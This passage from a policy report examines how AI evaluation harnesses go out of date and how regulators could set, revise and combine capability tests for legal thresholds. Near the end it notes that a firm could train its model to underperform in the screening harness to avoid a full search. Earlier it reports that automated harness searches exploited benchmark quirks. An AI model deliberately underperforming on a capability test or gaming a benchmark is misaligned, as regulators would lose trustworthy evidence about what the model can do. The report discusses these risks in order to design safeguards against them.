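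Public money would have to cover models like Firm C's if their developers have no revenue. The UK AI Security Institute set a modest precedent by funding an open collection of tests by Abbas and colleagues. They observe that organizations waste computing power reproducing one another's results, and propose a shared database of trusted logs. This could save a regulator a considerable amount, because a small firm that built on a model already in the database could start from the best harness on record.

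## How quickly each kind of test goes out of date

The best harness on record will not stay the best for long, because people keep finding better ways to use models that already exist. A test ages when the gap grows between a model's score in a frozen harness and what the same model can do with later methods. If B*_t(M) is the best known score for model M on date t, and the regulator froze the reference harness R on date 0, the model's shortfall in R has since grown by

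D_t(M, R) − D_0(M, R) = B*_t(M) − B*_0(M)

The score in R cancels out, so for a model that already existed on date 0, a good reference harness goes out of date as fast as a poor one, but the good one starts with a smaller shortfall.

A test can also stop working when its tasks become too easy. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a regulator couldn't use those tasks to enforce a 20-hour threshold. A better harness would not solve this problem, which requires longer tasks.

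A test isn't going out of date either when more capable models score higher on it, since it is working as intended. But an old harness may fit new models badly. *Harness-Zero* (2026) points out that a harness's code contains assumptions about how a model should act, and that these become outdated as models change. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have held back Claude Opus 4.5 in this way.

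Tests under all three rules go out of date, but in different ways. A reference harness falls behind between revisions. Under the strongest-known rule, each new test uses current methods, but last year's results may already be too low. A product harness improves with each update until its developer moves on to newer models and leaves any further work on older models to outsiders.

### What better harnesses have added to unchanged models

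The most striking examples are from 2024 and early 2025 and involve models that are no longer considered advanced. Each row compares one model in two harnesses.

| Model and benchmark | Weaker harness | Stronger harness | Attempts or computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 2% | 71% | One attempt in both |
| GPT-4 Turbo, advanced memory bugs | 32% | 36% | One attempt in both |
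| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 50% | 92% | Ten attempts, then five |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% | Probably more computation in the stronger harness |

The first two rows come from Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) described for Google's Project Zero. Meta's original test gave the model a program's source code and required an answer without written reasoning. Naptime let the model reason, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger.

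The gain on the harder memory bugs is less impressive than the published rise from 24% to 76%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's paper. Adding software that detects memory errors doubled that to 32% with the same harness, and Naptime added only 4 points on a single attempt. With 20 attempts, the harness mattered more, raising the score from 42% to 76%, but some of the programs had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the scores were 32% without Naptime and 55% with it.

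*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists results on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking exercises. The share of tasks solved was 40% in the original 2023 paper, 29% in Google DeepMind's tests in March 2024, 72% with a harness called EnIGMA that September, and 95% in Turtayev and colleagues' own tests that December. These results can't show how quickly the test goes out of date, because the models, the task sets and the number of attempts changed between them. DeepMind, for example, tested Gemini 1.0 and left out 19 of the 100 tasks.

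Their runs with GPT-4o alone are a fairer comparison. The benchmark's own harness allowed ten actions per attempt and showed the model only its five latest results, each cut to 500 characters. GPT-4o solved 43 of 85 tasks in that harness, and 79 in the new one with half as many attempts. Petrov and Volkov give 40% as GPT-4o's earlier score on this benchmark, but that seems to have been GPT-4's score.

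Most of that 42-point gain probably came from correcting a weak original setup, not from the test going out of date. The change that helped most was the ReAct loop, which Yao and colleagues had published in 2022, before InterCode-CTF existed. Much the same is true of Naptime. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already reviewed tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding and ways of choosing among several solutions. The original tests of 2023 and 2024 fell well short because their designers hadn't used methods that were already public.

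The last row comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). They built a deliberately simple harness and compared it with the best public entry that used the same model. They forecast that by January 2026 the best models would reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with a lot, a gap of 33 points. By then Claude Opus 4.5 had done far better in the simple Mini-SWE-agent than they expected, and the gap was about 4 points. The benchmark was also nearly exhausted, which would have narrowed the gap anyway.

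### Newer harnesses on fixed models in 2026

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) comes closest to measuring ageing directly. It ran 35 successive releases of the coding harness Qwen Code with one fixed model, and each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The study found no statistically significant improvement, according to *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026). With a hundred attempts per release, a gain of a few points could go undetected, but a rise as large as the one on InterCode-CTF would have been obvious.

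Brilliantov and colleagues found something similar in machine-learning competitions. By far the largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code itself, whereas earlier harnesses had the model write only a finished script. Once the model could do this, elaborate search strategies and teams of agents added nothing significant. With the same model, hardware and time, one long session in a minimal harness matched or beat four elaborate open-source harnesses for every leading model they tried. The smaller Gemma 4 31B was the only model that did better on average with one of the elaborate harnesses, and the difference was within the margin of error.

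These results suggest that harnesses go out of date in steps. A harness frozen before models could run their own code would have become badly outdated, whereas one frozen just afterwards might have lasted for years. A regulator can't know when the next step will come.

Automated search for better harnesses could make tests go out of date sooner. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model attempts a set of tasks, the system sorts its failures into patterns, and the model then proposes limited changes to its own harness. The system merges the changes that pass its checks and repeats the process, without changing the model's weights. *Harness-Zero* reports that harnesses from this kind of search raised average scores across six settings from 68.6% with Mini-SWE-agent alone to 78.1%.

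But much of the gain from automated search may not carry over to other tasks. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked harnesses from three search methods. They disabled any code that exploited quirks of the benchmark and gave the original harness as much computation as the new one used. In the 21 cases with a significant gain, benchmark quirks explained 54% of it on average and extra computation another 14%. One search produced a 503-line program that solved every task in a household simulation without calling the model.

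A legal test with a fixed budget would exclude the gains from extra computation. New tasks would remove some of the gains from quirks in the old ones, but not all if they were generated in the same way.

In this study, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 49 points on a mathematics benchmark, all from quirks, but nothing on SWE-bench Verified, where it may have had little room to improve. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, gained 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, and neither quirks nor computation explained much of that. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reviews other research that also found that the strongest models gain less from harness updates than mid-tier ones. But as Starace concluded from the GAIA results, we can't assume the gap will shrink as models improve.

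### Whether the next model matters more

Some researchers reply that work on harnesses achieves less than waiting six months for a better model. There is good evidence for this in software engineering. When Guo and colleagues compared models in the same harness, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 raised the score by 24 points. Mini-SWE-agent's score rose just as much when its model changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

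*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on reusing brain-research data and varied the model, the prompt and the harness separately. Newer models and a better prompt each improved scores significantly. Switching harnesses made no significant difference for Claude Opus and lowered GPT's score. These results support the reply only in part, because in a legal test the prompt is part of the harness, and the better prompt came from studying the agents' failures.

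The reply is strongest for hard tasks. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used automated search to improve a harness for the small model Qwen3-8B on questions that require facts from several documents. On first attempts, the small model then beat Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, in its original harness. On the hard questions, however, it never overtook the larger model, whether it had one attempt or 128, and none of the 40 harnesses from one search enabled it to do so. A long-task threshold would depend on problems of this kind, so harness improvements alone might take a weak model less far than its average score suggests.

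Comparing the two sources of progress is somewhat less relevant to a legal test, though, because the regulator will test the next model when it arrives. The results that can go out of date are those for models it has already cleared, and a model that scored 2 points below the threshold needs only a small improvement to cross it.

A threshold might also lead people to put more effort into harnesses. At present, a company that wants a more capable agent can wait for the next model. If the law restricted that model, the company would have a much stronger reason to improve the harness around a model just under the threshold. Estimates based on past rates of harness improvement could therefore be too low once a restriction applies.

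### How far published evaluations lag behind

A regulator would have trouble using academic papers to estimate how quickly tests go out of date, because many papers test old models and few describe the harness. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. They used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing.

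The median paper's model was 10.45 index points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. Of the 8,775 papers from 2025, 810 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5. In most of those 810, however, the model was identified only as "ChatGPT", so Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess the version.

The size of the lag is uncertain. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests, so for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Under other assumptions, the median lag ranges from about 4 to 15 points. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was 3.52 points. These papers may be unusual, since medical researchers report test dates far more often than researchers who study coding, but their median involves less guesswork.

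This audit measures which models researchers choose, not how harnesses age. Even so, legislators who base a threshold on published studies risk relying on results from models that are a generation old. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every applicable setting, such as reasoning mode, tools and scaffolding, so few of them would help a regulator work out how much harnesses had improved.

### A safety margin for a frozen harness

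A regulator can allow for ageing by setting a lower pass mark in the reference harness than the one the legislature has in mind. If the best known harness gains g points a year, the regulator revises R every P years, and each new version is already d years old when it comes into force, the margin has to be

m = g × (P + d)

With gains of 8 points a year, a revision every two years and a delay of six months, the margin is 8 × 2.5 = 20 points. If the legislature wants to restrict models that could succeed on 50% of the tasks, the restriction has to start at 30% in the reference harness.

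The calculation assumes that:

- R was the best known harness for every model on the day the regulator froze it.
- Gains arrive at a steady rate and are the same for every model.
- The tasks, the budget and the model itself stay the same.
- Scores contain no measurement error.

None of these is quite true. If R started 5 points short of the best harness, the margin must be 25. A margin based on the average gain doesn't protect against the models that gain most. If one model gains 12 points a year, its shortfall just before the revision is 30, so a model that could reach 55% would score 25% in R and pass.

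The figure of 8 points is also only illustrative. For a strong model on ordinary coding tasks, the Qwen Code and Opus 4.8 results suggest less. A new technique could bring much more in a single month. The margin grows in proportion:

| Gain per year | Margin with yearly revision | Margin with revision every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 points | 12 | 20 |
| 15 points | 22.5 | 37.5 |

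Both columns include the six-month delay. With gains of 15 points and a revision every two years, the restriction would start at 12.5% and would apply to a great many harmless models. In that case, frequent revision is the only sensible option.

A 20-point margin makes a large difference to the time horizon. If all the tasks take a person 20 hours and b is 1, lowering the pass mark from 50% to 30% lowers the horizon from 20 hours to about 8.6 hours.

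The fixed margin is also too strict for most of the cycle. On the day a new version comes into force, the shortfall is only 4 points, so a model that could reach 34% at best would score 30% and face the restriction. The regulator could instead publish a pass mark that starts at 46% and falls by 8 points a year to 30%, which would follow the expected shortfall more closely. The drawback is that the same score could pass in January and fail in December. A court might find that odd, but it could hardly call the change unforeseeable, since firms would know every value in advance.

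### Replacing the harness and retesting old models

METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 shows how a test can be replaced, although it changed the tasks and not the harness. The original version, from March 2025, covers models up to November 2025. The new version uses the same method with more tasks. METR's page presents both series and offers the raw data, so a reader can see which version a figure comes from.

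A regulator could go further and run the old harness (R1) and the new one (R2) on the same models and tasks before switching. The differences would show how much of a change in scores came from the harness, and whether some firms' models gained more than others. Both harnesses would need to be tuned with equal care for each model. Starace notes that METR's original paper put two to three engineer-weeks into tuning harnesses for two of its models and less into the rest. A model that had received little tuning under R1 might seem to gain a lot from R2 when the gain came from the extra tuning.

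The regulator then has to decide whether to move the pass mark. If it raises the mark so that exactly the same models pass under R2 as under R1, the revision achieves nothing, because it keeps R1's outdated results. The threshold should stay where the legislature put it, and any safety margin should return to its value for a newly issued harness. Some models that passed under R1 will then fail.

Retesting every cleared model would be slow. METR launches about 1,000 runs for each model. If each model took one to two weeks, one team retesting 30 cleared models one at a time would need 30 to 60 weeks, and R2 would be going out of date by then.

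The side-by-side trial can narrow down which models to retest. Suppose 12 models scored an average of 9 percentage points higher under R2 than under R1, and none gained more than 18. With a pass mark of 50%, the regulator would retest every model that had scored at least 32% under R1. It should also retest a few weaker models chosen at random, since 12 models are too few to establish the largest possible gain.

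Another approach is to make each clearance expire after a fixed period, such as two years, so that retests are spread out. Car regulators mostly avoid the problem by applying new tests only to new cars, as Europe did with its new emissions cycle. That would work badly for AI, because publishing a better harness makes old models more capable, whereas a better emissions test doesn't make old cars dirtier.

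### Citing a dated or a changing document

How a law refers to the harness determines whether a revision takes effect automatically. US federal agencies often make a technical document part of a regulation by citing it, which is called incorporation by reference. Under the Office of the Federal Register's rules, the citation covers only the edition that the Office approved. If the publisher issues a new edition, the agency has to amend its regulation before that edition binds anyone.

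A rule that cites a specific edition of a standard gives firms certainty, but the citation can stay in force long after that edition is out of date. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's forklift rule still cited a 1969 design standard when the agency proposed an update in 2022. Even a small fraction of that delay would leave a reference harness too outdated to be useful.

Congress can cite a changing document in a statute. Federal law on medicines refers to the United States Pharmacopeia, a privately published book of drug standards, together with "any supplement" to it. The usual objection is that a private body can then change the law without a vote. A change to METR's page might even do this by accident. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. If a statute had cited METR's time horizons without a version or date, that correction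 could have moved a model across the statute's threshold even though the model, harness and tasks had not changed.

European product law relies on dated standards that can be replaced. A product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies to the version whose reference the European Commission has published in the Official Journal. When a new version replaces it, the Commission usually sets a date until which firms may still rely on the old one. By contrast, the Code of Practice's term "state of the art" has no edition or date, and its meaning changes as the field does.

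For a test with criminal penalties, the statute should probably give the regulator the power to issue harnesses, and each official notice should name one exact version and the date it takes effect. A dated register of methods or a numbered product version would work the same way.

American law already allows something similar for drugs. The Attorney General can temporarily ban a new substance by publishing an order after 30 days' notice, and making or selling it then becomes a crime. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). An AI regulator with a similar power could replace a reference harness within weeks of a major new technique, without waiting for the next scheduled revision.

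## Rules that use more than one harness

Even if a regulator can replace its reference harness within weeks, some models will take the test in a harness that is out of date or doesn't suit them. A second result from another harness would reveal many of these cases. A statute could combine the two results in at least four ways:

1. Minimum-score rule: The regulator runs every model in the reference harness, and the result is the model's minimum score. Anyone may then submit a harness in which the model does better. The burden of proof is on whoever submits it, and an appointed laboratory reruns it on fresh tasks with the standard budget. If the rerun gives a higher score, that score replaces the first.
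2. Presumption rule: The reference result determines the model's status for the time being. The firm or the regulator has a fixed period, say 60 days, to rebut it, and whichever side does so bears the burden of proof. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the reference result stands.
3. Higher-score rule: One laboratory runs the model in both the reference harness and the developer's product, with the same tasks and budget. The higher score counts, so nobody has to prove which harness is better.
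4. Screening rule: Every model takes a short test in the reference harness. The restriction applies to models at or above the threshold, and the regulator clears those below a lower screening line. The regulator must search for the strongest known harness for each model in between, and the result of that search overrides the screening score.

### Fixed and tuned settings in computing benchmarks

Computer makers have long faced a similar choice. To show how fast their processors are, they run programs published by the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988. SPEC (2026) released the latest collection, SPEC CPU 2026, in May. The programs come as source code, which each tester has to compile into machine instructions. The compiler's settings affect how fast the programs run, much as a harness affects a model's score.

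The settings range from no optimization to heavy tuning of each program. SPEC explains that any single point in that range would seem arbitrary to somebody, so it allows two. For a "base" result, the tester must use the same settings for all programs in the same language within a suite. For a "peak" result, the tester may choose different settings for each program. Base is for users who want speed without tuning every program, and peak is for those willing to tune each one. A base result also counts as a valid peak result, but not the reverse.

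This pairing has lasted, but it did not settle how far testers may tune for the benchmark itself. In its 2017 rules, SPEC already expected optimizations to help programs outside the benchmark, but it conceded that the line was hard to draw and aimed mainly to raise awareness. SPEC's 2026 rules ban "benchmark specials" and add tests for them. For example, an optimization can qualify as legitimate if it makes at least one independently written, real-world program run more than 1.75% faster. An AI regulator could similarly require a submitted harness to improve results on tasks from outside the official test.

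MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems run AI models. Since the hardware and its software are under test, the model has to stay fixed. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entrants in the closed division must use the same model as the reference implementation, which allows an "apples-to-apples" comparison. The open division, which is meant to encourage innovation, lets them use a different model or retrain the model.

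The closed division has become the usual basis for comparison. AIwire (2025) reports that 23 organizations submitted nearly 18,000 results in the April 2025 round, with most of the activity in the closed division for data centres. To keep the two divisions distinct in advertising, MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares an open result with a closed one to identify every way in which the open result would not qualify as closed. Violators have three business days to take the material down, and MLCommons can bar them from future rounds. AMD wrote that its open entries in a later round "fully satisfied all the same rules" as closed ones, but a reader would have to examine the submission to check this.

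Companies enter both benchmarks to get high scores, so SPEC can make peak results optional. In an autonomy test, the tuned result is most likely to trigger the restriction, so few firms would volunteer it. The law would have to require that result or let someone else produce it.

### AI leaderboards with separate tracks

Some AI leaderboards now make the same division. The full SWE-bench leaderboard compares any kind of coding system, while the Bash Only track runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. Bash Only is now the default view for SWE-bench Verified.

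The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation adopted two harnesses after a dispute. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, launched in March 2026, puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. The official leaderboard at first excluded custom harnesses, because the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the harness. The Decoder reports a test that supports this concern. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

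The fixed harness also left much of a model's ability unmeasured. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) contested the official result for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the record when it grew long. In one game where no leading model had solved more than the first level on the official leaderboard, Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's harness.

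ARC Prize now has a standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses the developer's own methods of managing context. By policy, it reports the two sets of results separately because they "answer different evaluation questions". *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score.

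A statute has to produce one verdict, while readers of a leaderboard can choose which score they care about. Suppose a restriction applied at scores of 80% or more on a test like this one. Astra would escape it in the standard harness. Under the higher-score rule, the restriction would apply if the regulator treated the adapter as part of OpenAI's product. Under the presumption rule, Astra would be unrestricted until the regulator found settings that raised its score to 80%. OpenAI published such settings in July because it wanted a higher score, but a firm facing a restriction would have kept them secret.

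### The three firms under each rule

In the earlier example of three firms and a 50% threshold, using the reference harness alone restricted only Firm B. The combined rules change the status of the other two firms. The table assumes a screening line of 45%.

| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score | Restricted once someone demonstrates its product's 55% | Restricted at once | Restricted once someone demonstrates 53% |
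| Presumption | Restricted if the regulator proves the 55% | Restricted unless it discredits its 52% | Restricted if the regulator finds the harness that gives 53% |
| Higher score | Restricted at 55% | Restricted at 52% | Free at 44%, because it has no product |
| Screening | Restricted after a search finds 58% | Restricted at once | Free at 44%, without a search |

Firm A loses its exemption under every rule except possibly the presumption rule, where the regulator would need only a subscription to A's product to make its case. Firm C's status depends on whether anyone tests its model thoroughly. Under the minimum-score rule, its competitors A and B would have a good reason to do so. Under the screening rule, lowering the threshold from 45% to 40% would trigger a full search on C's model.

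The higher-score rule would leave C free no matter how thoroughly the regulator tested the other two. It is the closest of the four to the EU Code's requirement, which covers both misuse and expected use. But the Code's misuse requirement would still apply to an open-weight model without a product, whereas the higher-score rule needs a fallback harness for such models.

### How luck affects the higher result

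Counting the higher of two results brings back some of the best-of-many bias. If two harnesses are equally good and their errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the higher result is on average too high by

(σ / √π) × √(1 − ρ)

With 100 tasks and independent errors, σ is about 5 points and the bias is 2.8 points. If the errors are correlated because both harnesses attempt the same tasks, with ρ at 0.5, the bias is 2 points. For a model with a true success rate of 45% in both harnesses, the chance of reaching a 50% threshold by luck rises from 18% with one harness to 33% with two independent results. These errors are manageable because the number of harnesses is fixed at two, so the regulator can calculate the bias before the test and use more tasks or a slightly higher threshold.

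The minimum-score rule has no such limit, since anyone may submit another harness, and there would probably be many submissions. Strands Agents, for example, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5 in a harness whose code it has published. Such claims need checking. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where outsiders can enter their own harnesses, most scores are self-reported and come from public tasks.

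To verify an exceptional entry, ARC Prize reviews the code, limits running costs to $10,000 and tests the system on non-public tasks. It accepts an ARC-AGI-3 score if the results on public and non-public tasks are within 15 points of each other. That margin is too loose for a legal threshold, so the regulator should ignore the claimed score and use only the rerun.

Fresh tasks don't remove the bias if the regulator keeps granting reruns. Suppose ten people each submit a harness, the model's true success rate is 45% in every one, and each rerun uses 400 new tasks. A single rerun has about a 2.5% chance of reaching 50%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 22%.

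SPEC requires a tester who runs each program only twice to report the slower run. Under a similar rule, a submitted harness would have to reach the threshold in two separate reruns, and the chance that any of the ten succeeded by luck would fall below 1%. A harness that really gave Firm C's model 53% would still pass both reruns about 80% of the time.

The safeguard is much weaker for a model just under the line. If its true rate were 49% in all ten harnesses, it would pass both reruns in at least one of them about three times in four. So the regulator should also limit how many submissions it tests for each model in a year, and start with those that do best on the tuning tasks.

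### Who can afford to rebut a result

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation. A provider may already argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it used less.

The regulator can rebut a low autonomy score by demonstrating a higher one, but a firm can't rebut a high score merely by producing a low one, because the model has still completed the tasks in the reference harness. It has to show that the high score was wrong, for example because the model looked up the answers or the grading program made mistakes. If the law restricts only sales, the firm could also argue that customers can't get the same performance from its product.

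A large firm has an advantage in both kinds of dispute. If Firm B's 52% came from 400 tasks, it represents 208 successes, and discrediting nine of them would bring the score below 50%. A firm with many engineers could read every log and might well find nine doubtful successes. It would have no reason to point out failures that should have counted as successes. A small firm with an equally faulty result might not have the staff to check the logs. The appointed laboratory should therefore regrade all the logs, including those of failed attempts, whenever either side raises a plausible fault, and the firm should not have to pay the whole cost.

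When the score is low, the regulator is the one that needs engineers. OpenAI's staff could see why Sol had done badly because they knew their own interface, but an outside team might have spent weeks on the same problem. The law could require developers to hand over their recommended settings and any higher score they have recorded. A firm could still avoid recording a higher score, so the regulator would need its own team to search for better settings.

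A presumption also suits licensing better than criminal law. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a jury instruction may not shift the burden of proof on an element of a crime to the defendant. Under a law such as S. 5493, prosecutors would still have to prove that the model had the banned capability. They could use the reference result as evidence, but they could not require the defendant to disprove it.

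### When a cheap screen misses a model

Screening could save a lot of work. Suppose 90 models score below the threshold in the reference harness, 60 of them far below. At 1,900 attempts per search, as in the earlier cost example, searching all 90 would take 171,000 attempts, while searching only the 30 near the threshold would take 57,000.

The saving is safe only if the screening line is low enough. With T for the threshold and D_max for the largest shortfall of any model in the reference harness, the line c has to satisfy

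c ≤ T − D_max

In the three-firm example, Firm A has the largest shortfall, at 12 points, so the line should be no higher than 38%. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 points apart. With a gap that large and an 80% threshold, the line would have to be below 43%, and many more models would need a full search.

A regulator might be tempted to use the average shortfall instead. Zhang and colleagues provide data that show the danger. They chose three models with similar results on a public coding leaderboard and ran them in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These are the scores in the simplest and the most elaborate harness:

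| Model | Minimal harness | Full harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |

The average gain is 10 points. If the threshold were 64% in the full harness, a regulator that subtracted the average would set its screening threshold at 54% in the minimal harness. It would search GPT-5.4, find a score of 63.5% and clear it. It would also clear GLM-5.1 without a search, although that is the only model over the 64% threshold. Each score is an average of only two runs, so differences of 2 or 3 points between models may be due to chance. But the regulator would face the same uncertainty, and could not tell from the screening scores which model would gain most.

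More screening tasks would reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of differences in how well models suit the harness. Adding a second cheap harness would do more to reduce the effect of those differences. In the statistical model that Hardy and colleagues use, averaging over two harnesses halves the variance they cause. For a screen, searching any model that reaches the line in either harness would be safer still, though some of those searches would be unnecessary.

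The screening result also depends partly on luck. With 100 tasks, Firm A's model, at 46%, would fall below a 45% threshold about 38% of the time and miss the harness search that would have found its 58% score. A firm could also avoid the search deliberately by training its model to do badly in the one harness used for screening.

Random searches of cleared models would discourage this only a little. If 3 of the 60 cleared models were over the threshold, full searches of 6 chosen at random would have only about a 28% chance of including any of the 3. The regulator would do better to pick models that look suspicious, such as those trained with far more computation than others with similar scores, or those that customers use for much longer tasks than the screening results suggest.
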